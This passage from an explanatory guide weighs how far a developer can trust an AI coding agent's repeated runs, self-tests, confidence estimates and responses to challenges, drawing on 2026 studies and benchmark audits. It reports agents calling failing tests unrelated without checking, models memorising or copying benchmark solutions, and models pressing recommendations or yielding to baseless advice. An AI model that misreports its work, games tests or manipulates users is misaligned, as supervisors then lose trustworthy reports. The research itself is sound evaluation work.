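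Reasoning, the step-by-step working that many recent models produce before they answer, may be part of the explanation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, leaving everything else about each model unchanged. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. The increase also appeared on problems that both versions got wrong, so it can't be explained only by reasoning leaving the harder problems unsolved.

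Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A supervisor should therefore start with more trust in a reasoning model's answers, but increase that trust less when the model repeats an answer.

How much repeated agreement shows about correctness seems to depend on how readily a model agrees with itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 comparisons, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its most common answer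 was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was very weak evidence of correctness.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to think step by step, did better. It was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases and 42% of all its cases. The course members didn't record which model versions they used, but in Ding's smaller rerun with a recorded version, GPT-4.1 also agreed with itself more than the mini model did and was no more accurate.

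### Coding agents that fail the same way every time

A coding agent's runs might diverge more than short exam answers, because the agent can read files, run commands and notice that something is wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A patch counts as a fix if it passes tests that the agents never see.

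| | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks where all five runs submitted and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the pattern in the last column "silent semantic failure". The agent finishes normally and submits a plausible patch in all five runs, but none of the patches works. Such tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs.

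GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so a submission was no evidence that the patch was correct. Gemini submitted less often, and 71% of its submitted patches passed. Gemini was not necessarily better at judging its own work, since in some of its failed runs it repeated the same commands until it ran out of steps. But a supervisor could see that those runs had failed, whereas GPT-5's failed runs looked successful.

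For most tasks, either all five runs passed or none did. This is close to the second kind of agent described above, whose repeated runs reveal little. In one case, the correct fix was to remove a few lines that silently converted a certain kind of data. In all five runs, Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way in all five of its runs.

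The wrong patches also resembled each other. For GPT-5, the text of patches from the five failed runs overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches written for different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agent rebuilds the same wrong fix each time. But any two attempts at the same bug will tend to edit the same file, and so overlap more than patches for different tasks, whether or not they work. Wrong patches seem no less alike than patches in general. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29, and the difference was not large for the other three models either. If Mehta used the same measure for both figures, as seems likely, a supervisor who compared the five patches would learn almost nothing about whether they worked.

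Mehta also tested what agents do when there is nothing to fix. For ten of the tasks, he applied the correct patch before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to find that the bug was gone and submit nothing. All four agents edited the correct code in most runs (60% to 90%, depending on the model), and only GPT-5 responded correctly with any regularity, in 40% of its runs. The bug report gave the agents a reason to expect a bug, and ten tasks is a small sample. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a proposed fix as evidence that the agent found a fault.

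Asking the agents to explain themselves first did not correct the misreadings. When Mehta told them to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing, GPT-5's pass rate went from 44% to 46% and Claude's stayed at 65%. No person read those plans, though a developer who did might have spotted the mistakes.

### What agents predict about their own success

The developer could ask the agent how likely its fix is to work instead of counting matching runs. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks that often require changes to several files. After an agent wrote a patch, a separate run of the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. This second run could read the code but not execute the tests.

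In a second version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The last two columns below show the effect.

| | Success rate | Predicted success | AUROC | Predicted after bug-finding | AUROC after bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

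All three models were badly overconfident. The low AUROC is a bigger problem for the developer, since it means the reviewers gave failing patches nearly the same scores as working ones. Estimates made before any code existed separated the two slightly better, although the samples were too small to be sure. Before seeing any code, one reviewer gave a task a 45% chance of success because it would require knowing an exact setting name. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

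Growing doubt was no better as a signal of whether a task would succeed. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

Bug-finding review lowered the estimates for all three models. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, which in signal detection terms is a shift in criterion without a change in sensitivity. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on the patches that failed. If this difference holds up, the review helped them distinguish good patches from bad ones, but with 100 tasks it could be chance. The review also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

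The reviewer's written objections may be more useful to a supervisor than its score. One patch was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer called it consistent with similar code and gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because a later function would drop the identifier before anyone saw it. A developer can check a claim like that in a minute, and in this case the patch did fail.

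Other measures of a model's confidence have similar weaknesses. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to rate their own confidence, and all three produced ratings above the actual success rate. The ratings were still useful for ranking cases, unlike those of most reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to each fragment of code as they write it. For the older open model CodeLlama, the average probability was 0.962 in programs that passed and 0.956 in programs that failed. In the least certain tenth of each program, the averages were further apart, at 0.703 and 0.651, but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

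### Agreement between different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, a different model might catch them. Tan and colleagues found some evidence for this. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also found that a detector recognised self-consistent errors better when it used a second model's internal states as well as the first's.

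Later results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. Both models were wrong on 282 items, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently, and on 159 of the 282 both were consistently wrong. Hard questions account for some of the excess, since both models can fail a difficult question for unrelated reasons. The results don't directly contradict the 9.6%, because multiple-choice questions leave fewer ways to be wrong and Tan and colleagues counted only repetitions of the same error. But Ding's exploratory check found that at least the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict.

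Coding agents also share failures. Seven of Mehta's 50 tasks produced silent semantic failure in at least three of the four models, and all four models failed to solve eight of the 50 in every run. Llama 4 had silent semantic failures on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did, but it had them on 33 of the 50 tasks overall, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of 12 or 13.

In the most lopsided result, from Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of tasks before any work began, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. When the researchers asked the models to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Because attempts succeeded only 22% to 35% of the time, unanimous forecasts of success were bound to be wrong most of the time. These forecasts were about whether an attempt would succeed,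 so the 13% doesn't measure how reliable a patch is when three models write it independently.

### When the tests are wrong

Both coding studies use hidden tests to decide whether a patch is correct, so a correct patch that fails a faulty test counts as an error. If five runs produce the same correct patch and it fails the faulty test each time, the result looks exactly like silent semantic failure.

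OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

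The audit examined the kind of task that models often fail repeatedly, so it bears directly on Mehta's results. If 59.4% of GPT-5's 19 silent failures came from flawed tasks, and every patch rejected on those tasks was correct, about eight silent failures would remain and GPT-5's success rate would rise from 44% to about 66%. Assuming that all those patches were correct is extreme, because a model can also submit a bad patch for a task with a bad test. The eight tasks that no model solved deserve the most suspicion. Mehta describes such tasks as traps in which the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the real fix, but a test that requires something not requested in the report would produce the same pattern.

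The audit also found that all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so some passes may reflect recall and make agents look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 could recite the code to be removed in the data-conversion task described above, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed five times.

SWE-bench Pro, which Kaddour and colleagues used, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Some of these faults favour the agents. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers named most often was a test that an incomplete fix could pass.

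In the worst case for Kaddour and colleagues' result, 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and all 30 rejected a correct patch. GPT's true success rate would then be 65% against a predicted 73%, and Claude's would be 57% against 61%, so most of their overconfidence would disappear. Gemini's would still be large, with a true success rate of 52% against a predicted 77%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since some broken tasks would have accepted bad patches and agents would have failed others anyway. But the size of the overconfidence is much less certain than it appears from the table.

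Labeling errors would explain only part of the weak discrimination. If GPT's reviewer had given the 30 wrongly rejected patches the same spread of scores as the accepted ones, correcting the labels would raise its AUROC from 0.58 to about 0.65. Many failing patches would still score higher than working ones.

The success rates are also out of date. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may not reflect skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Still, a model that predicts a 77% success rate and succeeds 80% of the time is no longer overconfident on average. The rise in pass rates does not show whether newer agents are better at telling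 which of their patches will fail.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement across repeated runs is better evidence of correctness in some settings. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 simulated office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and sending an email, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. When a model used nearly the same sequence of tools every time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. The inputs to those tools, such as search terms, varied a good deal without affecting success.

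Some of that gap comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools, so a run that skipped one both failed and made the model look inconsistent. Vague requests also lowered consistency, so part of the gap may reflect the task rather than the model's reliability on it. The result still makes sense for short, familiar procedures. If the usual mistake is a slip, such as forgetting to check the calendar, it will show up in only some runs, whereas a misreading of the task will show up in all of them.

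*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gives another reason not to dismiss repeated runs. The study tested ways to flag, with little computation, the confident errors of a small language model that runs on users' own devices. A classifier that used only what a user can see in the response did no better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Only comparing five sampled answers worked reliably on both factual questions and maths problems.

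The table below gives likelihood ratios calculated from each study's overall success rate and its success rate when runs agreed. The last column applies each ratio to a fix that the developer thinks has a 60% chance of being correct.

| What agrees | Right overall | Right when runs agree | Likelihood ratio | 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent votes, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 5.1 | 0.88 |
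| Order of tools in office tasks (Yagubyan) | 77% | 90% | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, thinking step by step, on science questions (Ding) | 58% | 72% | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 91% | 94% | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 on science questions (Ding) | 48% | 52% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 submitting a patch in all five runs (Mehta) | 44% | 44% | 1.0 | 0.60 |

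The studies define agreement differently, so the order of their ratios is only approximate. But none of the measured ratios comes near the figure for independent votes, and the developer would need a ratio of more than 20 to accept a fix unchecked. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available in late 2026. The findings on model size and reasoning suggest, by extrapolation, that stronger models will make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them.

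Agreement between runs is most informative when the system's answers often differ, because a system that nearly always gives the same answer also repeats its errors. Agreement should also be more informative when there are many possible answers, since mistakes are then unlikely to coincide. Ding found stronger correlations on competition maths, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on four-option questions. However, having many possible answers doesn't guarantee that consistent answers are correct. In the finance study, calculation questions had the highest share of consistent errors.

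Consistency is also a poor basis for choosing between systems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to known medical mistakes, after allowing for their scores on medical benchmarks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) compared how consistently coding agents behaved across tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.81 for consistency and a large Llama model scored 0.07, but they solved similar shares of their tasks, 25% and 26% respectively. The GPT-4o figure comes from only 116 runs, and the systems may also have differed in the software around the model.

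A team can measure the likelihood ratio for its own agent. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on agreement. The developer could take 40 old bugs whose fixes she knows and run the agent five times on each. Suppose the first run is right on 24 bugs and wrong on 16, and the other four runs all match it on 18 of the 24 and 8 of the 16. The ratio is then 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. With so few bugs the estimate is rough, but it would show whether agreement is useful enough to justify the extra runs.

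Checking the fix itself will often be a better use of her time. The twelve-minute check in the worked example caught 80% of wrong fixes and never flagged a right one. Passing the check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5, and raises her belief that the fix is right from 0.60 to 0.88, as much as if five independent votes had agreed.

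## What a retry or a challenge changes

Before she decides on the third fix, the developer at the online shop can type "try again" or say that she thinks the fix is wrong. Either reply takes seconds and gets her a new response, but that response may not contain new evidence.

### Trying again in the same session

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly retries stop helping. They gave 18 language models HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and allowed up to five retries on each exercise that a model got wrong. The earlier attempts stayed in view. To the results they fitted the curve

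*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−*λt*),

where *E*₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of retry *t*, and *λ* sets how fast it declines. Effectiveness falls by half after ln 2/*λ* attempts and by 80% after ln 5/*λ*. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, *λ* was 0.7553, so half the effectiveness was gone after 0.92 attempts and 80% after 2.13. Each retry was a little less than half as effective as the one before.

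Effectiveness here seems to mean the share of still-unsolved exercises that an attempt solves. On that reading, the curve gives these figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Attempt | Unsolved before it | Share solved | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 164 | 71% | 116 |
| Retry 1 | 48 | 33% | 16 |
| Retry 2 | 32 | 16% | 5 |
| Retry 3 | 27 | 7% | 2 |
| Retry 4 | 25 | 3% | 1 |
| Retry 5 | 24 | 2% | 0 |

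The total is 140, and the model actually solved 141.

A curve can fall even if the retries themselves don't get worse, because the easy exercises drop out first. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each exercise in one half of a set and a 10% chance in the other half, and earlier attempts don't affect later ones. On average, it will solve 50% of the set on the first attempt, 18% of the remainder on the second and 11% of what is left on the third. Whether or not retries get worse, a bug that has survived two attempts is probably hard for this agent. But clearing the conversation can help only if the earlier attempts are harming the later ones.

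### Starting afresh

Adnan and Kuhn tested that directly. They kept the limit of six attempts but cleared the conversation when, according to the curve, effectiveness would have fallen by 50% or 80%, leaving the model with only the original problem. That point came after one to five attempts, depending on the model.

Average accuracy across the nine models tested rose from 81% to about 85% with either cut-off. All nine improved with the later cut-off, while seven improved with the earlier one and the other two each solved one fewer exercise. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6% to 82.3% by solving 16 more exercises. The models got no extra attempts, so those can't explain the gains. The failed attempts seem to have held the models back, even though they came with error messages that should have helped.

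Some of the gains amount to one or two exercises and could be luck. The exercises are far easier than most real bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, solved all 164 within about two attempts, so no curve could be fitted to its results. The curve for GPT-4 fitted poorly. A developer can't use the value of *λ* for an old model on short exercises to decide when to give up on a current agent.

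### What current agents do with a failure report

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 61 tasks, each building one software feature in stages. When a stage failed its tests, the agent received a description of the failing behaviour and could revise its work up to twice, with its code and conversation intact. This resembles the developer telling her agent that the report still shows duplicates.

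Of 733 failed stages, 95 (13.0%) passed after the first revision. Of the 638 that still failed, 18 (2.8%) passed after the second. GPT-6 Astra, which completed the most tasks overall, repaired 7 of its 58 failed stages, all at the first revision.

In the worked example, a working fix saves an hour and a check takes twelve minutes, so even a perfect check is worthwhile only if the fix has more than a 20% chance of working. The first retry has a 13% chance, so she loses about four minutes on average by asking for it and checking it. The second has a 2.8% chance, and she loses about ten. If rerunning the report and counting the orders takes only three minutes, the first retry is worthwhile but the second still isn't.

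Her chances with a single bug may be better than 13%. A stage counted as repaired only when everything requested so far worked, so one persistent fault could make several stages fail and be counted each time. Repair rates also varied by task. Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for 354 of the 733 failures, and the agents repaired only 4% of those within two revisions, compared with 26% of the rest.

In 19 of the 91 cases where an agent fixed a requirement, another stated requirement still failed. Of the requirements that had passed once and were tested again later, 11.4% failed. So after a retry, the developer should check the sales totals for ordinary days as well as the duplicates she complained about.

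The same experiment provides some evidence about fresh starts with current models. Feng and colleagues ran the staged version of every task twice for each model, once with failure reports and once without. In the set without reports, 354 runs failed. In 57 of those cases, the same model completed the same task in the set with reports but never received one, so feedback can't explain the success. A clean second run would therefore have turned at least 16% of the failures into successes.

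### The agent's own tests

The agent's third message came with passing tests, and a retry would probably produce more. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such results with those of hidden tests. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 features in stages and were never told that a stage had failed.

When agents attempting the same stage got different final self-test results, 52.9% of those whose tests passed had code that met the new requirements, as did 47.9% of those whose tests failed. Across all stages, the figures were 52.7% and 45.2%, and the overall rate was 50.4%. Passing self-tests therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise the developer's belief that a fix works from 0.60 to 0.62, while failing self-tests would lower it to 0.55.

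An agent that misunderstands a request can write tests containing the same misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues identified 239 stages where the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. Each stage was either the first of its task or came directly after a passed stage. In 54% of them, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong. These failures don't seem to come from faulty hidden tests, which cast doubt on some of the earlier coding results. In a sample of 60 such stages, Wang checked the first expectation that the code failed to meet. The written specifications stated it in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

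Agents finished 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they called the failure unrelated to their change or already present. The agent had checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the code it started from. Some of the dismissals were surely right, since 45% of stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests. If the developer's agent says that a failing test has nothing to do with its change, she can ask it to run that test on the old code.

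The history of the session was much better evidence than the latest tests.

| | Met the new requirements | Met them when self-tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous stage had passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Previous stage had failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test added one or two percentage points in either row, while the outcome of the previous stage made a difference of nearly 50. Part of that gap exists because some tasks are harder throughout, but it was still 44 points when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage. The developer has already seen two fixes fail, so she should start from a low estimate of the third fix's chances, however many tests it passes.

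Agents rarely noticed what had gone wrong earlier. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It did notice in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them. This might suggest that pointing out the error solves most of the problem, but the low recovery rates after Feng and colleagues' failure reports make that doubtful. Agents may mostly notice the errors that are easy to fix. (The two benchmarks aren't independent of each other. The same six people wrote both papers, and most of them work at Tencent, which has its own models in the comparison.)

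What an agent tests also matters. Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that ended in failure after feedback. In 75.3% of them, the agent had skipped the check of what the user would actually do, or had tested a stand-in. One agent tested an internal routine for merging data, which worked, while the live service kept using the old behaviour. The developer's agent would make the same mistake if it tested the adding-up function on five invented orders and never ran the nightly report. Feng and colleagues didn't give the same figure for successful runs, so the 75.3% can't show how much skipping the check raises the risk of failure. But it shows that an agent may complete many tests without running the one the developer needs.

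### Telling the agent that it is wrong

A developer who tells the agent "I think that's wrong" gives it an opinion but no new facts about the bug. Around 2023, researchers began testing how language models react to such challenges by following their answers with questions like "Are you sure?", and found that the models often abandoned correct answers. A later experiment found that the same model held to its answers too firmly in some cases and changed them too readily in others.

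In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%, and let it answer again. The other model did not exist, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer.

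Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its own visible answer when it received no advice. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden.

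Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With the answer hidden, disagreement moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, while agreement moved it by about the right amount. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not change anyone's mind. Gemma still switched more often than not when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

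Copying doesn't fully explain why the model keeps its earlier answers. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as its own, it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time. In the other 25.5% of cases, it kept an answer it would never have given unprompted.

GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma also stuck to answers that were visible to them. All of these models are old now, and choosing between two latitudes is very different from repairing a program. A coding agent can also respond to a challenge by running code, which Gemma could not do. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a second opinion from the session that produced the first.

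### Why neither yielding nor persisting is proof

As with repeated answers, a model's reaction to a challenge is evidence only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose the developer's agent backs down from 40% of its right fixes and 60% of its wrong ones. The developer gives the current fix a 60% chance of being right. If the agent backs down, the chance falls to 50%, and if it persists, the chance rises to 69%. Both figures are below the 71% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the worked example.

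When Gemma yielded to advice, that was probably some evidence that its original answer was wrong. It changed its less confident answers more often, and its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88. But it also yielded to an adviser who was guessing, and when it could see its answer and received no advice, it kept right and wrong answers alike. A supervisor would need to test her own agent on old bugs to learn how well its reactions indicate whether an answer is right.

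If the developer says that the fix looks wrong and the agent agrees, her message may have caused the agreement, so treating it as a second opinion could count her doubt twice. She can avoid most of this problem by reporting what she saw instead of her conclusion. For example, "Order 1047 appears twice in last night's report" gives the agent something to explain, and she can check whether the explanation fits.

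### When the model argues back

A model that stands by its answer will usually give reasons, which may sway the person checking it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how the model responded when the consultants questioned its work.

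When a consultant first challenged the AI, it added statistics and detail to support its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and recommend that people check facts outside the chat.

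Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Both figures could be correct if 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them tried to check the model's output, in which case most never questioned it.

The educational technology writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and that a model asked to validate its answer is responding as people do. These are good objections to calling the behaviour manipulation. Someone who asks for a justification has little reason to complain about getting one, and if no brand was clearly the best choice, persisting was not an error.

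Retries and challenges matter less for a supervisor deciding what to believe. GPT-4's later replies drew mostly on the same case material as its first, so a consultant who found the fourth reply more convincing than the first had seen more arguments but little new evidence. The study doesn't show how often this leads people to accept wrong answers. Walsh quotes a researcher who says that users are persuaded or worn down, but gives no rate.

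The researchers also suggest that companies use separate AI "judge agents" to criticise a system's output. These agents would not have the first model's bias towards its own answer. But different models make many of the same errors, so a judge's approval should count for less than a specific objection that someone can verify.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude models to point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of the person they are working for, and to be honest about what they did and how confident they are. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. They may push back politely but should leave the decision to the user, and the facts they give should not depend on what the user seems to want to hear.

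Under both sets of rules, an agent can carry out an instruction that it thinks is wrong, so the developer shouldn't read its compliance as agreement. If she tells it to drop the third fix and it does, she learns only that it follows instructions. She can ask separately whether it still thinks the fix was right and what result would change its view.

Gemma's behaviour under pressure would break these rules, but neither company made Gemma. Wang and colleagues' results are more relevant to current models, though they concern honesty more than deference. An agent that calls a failing test unrelated without checking is making an unverified claim, and the ten agents together did this in most stages that ended with a failing test. Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures for Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so their results don't show how well either model follows its company's rules.

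### What to do after the third fix

The developer's best next step is to get a new observation. She can have the agent run the nightly report on a copy of the real data, list every order number that appears twice, and show where each copy first enters the calculation. She should read the raw output herself, since the agent's summary could repeat its earlier mistake. If there are no duplicates, she has far better evidence for the third fix than the agent's own tests gave her. If there are some, she knows more about the bug than she did after three attempts. For example, if both copies are already in the table before the adding-up function runs, the agent has been changing the wrong function, however confident it is.

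If the fix has failed, she should start afresh instead of asking for a fourth attempt. That means restoring the original code as well as clearing the conversation. Adnan and Kuhn's exercises left no other files behind, but a coding agent's earlier edits stay in the project, and Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to errors left over from earlier ones. She should give the new session the original task and the list of duplicates, and leave out the three failed patches and the agent's explanations. (Adnan and Kuhn supplied only the original problem, so adding the list goes beyond what they tested. It seems safe, because the list is a fact about the data and doesn't point to any particular fix.)

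She can next try a different model, either to attempt the bug from scratch or to review a patch. Four of the models that Feng and colleagues tested each completed 43 of the 61 tasks, but not the same 43. In any pair of these models, each completed 3 to 7 of the 18 tasks that the other had failed, or 17% to 39%. Some of that is chance, since a second run of the same model completed at least 16% of the tasks it had failed. The evidence for trying the same model first is therefore thin, and the main reason to do so is convenience. If she already has a second model set up, she can go straight to it. If she only wants a review, she can also paste the patch into a new session and present it as someone else's work, which removed Gemma's bias toward its own answer.

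After that she should take the work over. In Feng and colleagues' tests, there were nine tasks that all 12 models failed. Inconsistent records of the same thing in different parts of the program were the main cause of about a third of the failed runs on those tasks, compared with 3% of the failed runs on other tasks. Duplicate orders could easily be a fault of that kind, for example if the website and the payment system each record a sale and the report reads both. A fourth or fifth patch to the adding-up function would not fix it. The list of duplicates will still be useful, because it shows her which two records to compare first.

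## Experiments on people given confident advice

Experiments can measure how people react to confident advice, such as when a developer is told for the third time that a bug is gone after the first two claims were wrong. Researchers control how often the advice is right, then count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of repeated confident advice. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

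The adviser was GPT-4.5 or, in the last experiment, GPT-5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants were told the right answer after each conversation (outcome feedback). The adviser expressed confidence about a different question each time, whereas the developer's agent keeps returning to the same bug.

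The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the adviser. The fifth question was the one each participant had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong and switching was always a mistake. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
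|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, hint | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, hint | 6% | 16% |

When people learned whether the advice was right, they followed the adviser with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, even after four wrong answers in a row. The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.

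The 67% also shows a risk of relying on feedback. Those participants gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of because an adviser that had already given four correct answers argued for a wrong one. They had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was, but they couldn't learn from it whether the adviser was right this time. A supervisor whose agent has just fixed four bugs in a row faces the same risk with the fifth.

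People were much easier to sway when they knew little. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question on which participants were only 21% to 23% confident. With feedback, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. In the experiment with feedback, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice. Participants switched to false answers about as readily as to true ones (82% and 76%), so they were no more accurate after the conversations than before.

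Trust in the AI started high. In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant and always received feedback. The first time they disagreed with their adviser, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by another person. By the fifth question, 90% switched if GPT-5 had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Trust had little room to rise, so feedback mattered mainly when it exposed mistakes.

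Noticing an error did not have the same effect as feedback. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people resisted many of the false claims on the early questions, where they were confident of their own answers. When they disagreed with the adviser, 83% switched if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet they trusted both advisers equally on the fifth question. A supervisor who catches a mistake may correct it without lowering her opinion of the system. Keeping a written count of the mistakes might help, though these experiments didn't test that.

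She shouldn't wait for the AI to admit it is wrong. Across the four experiments, the models backed down in 4% of conversations. In all but one of these, the model was defending a false answer, so backing down was strong evidence of an error. But GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

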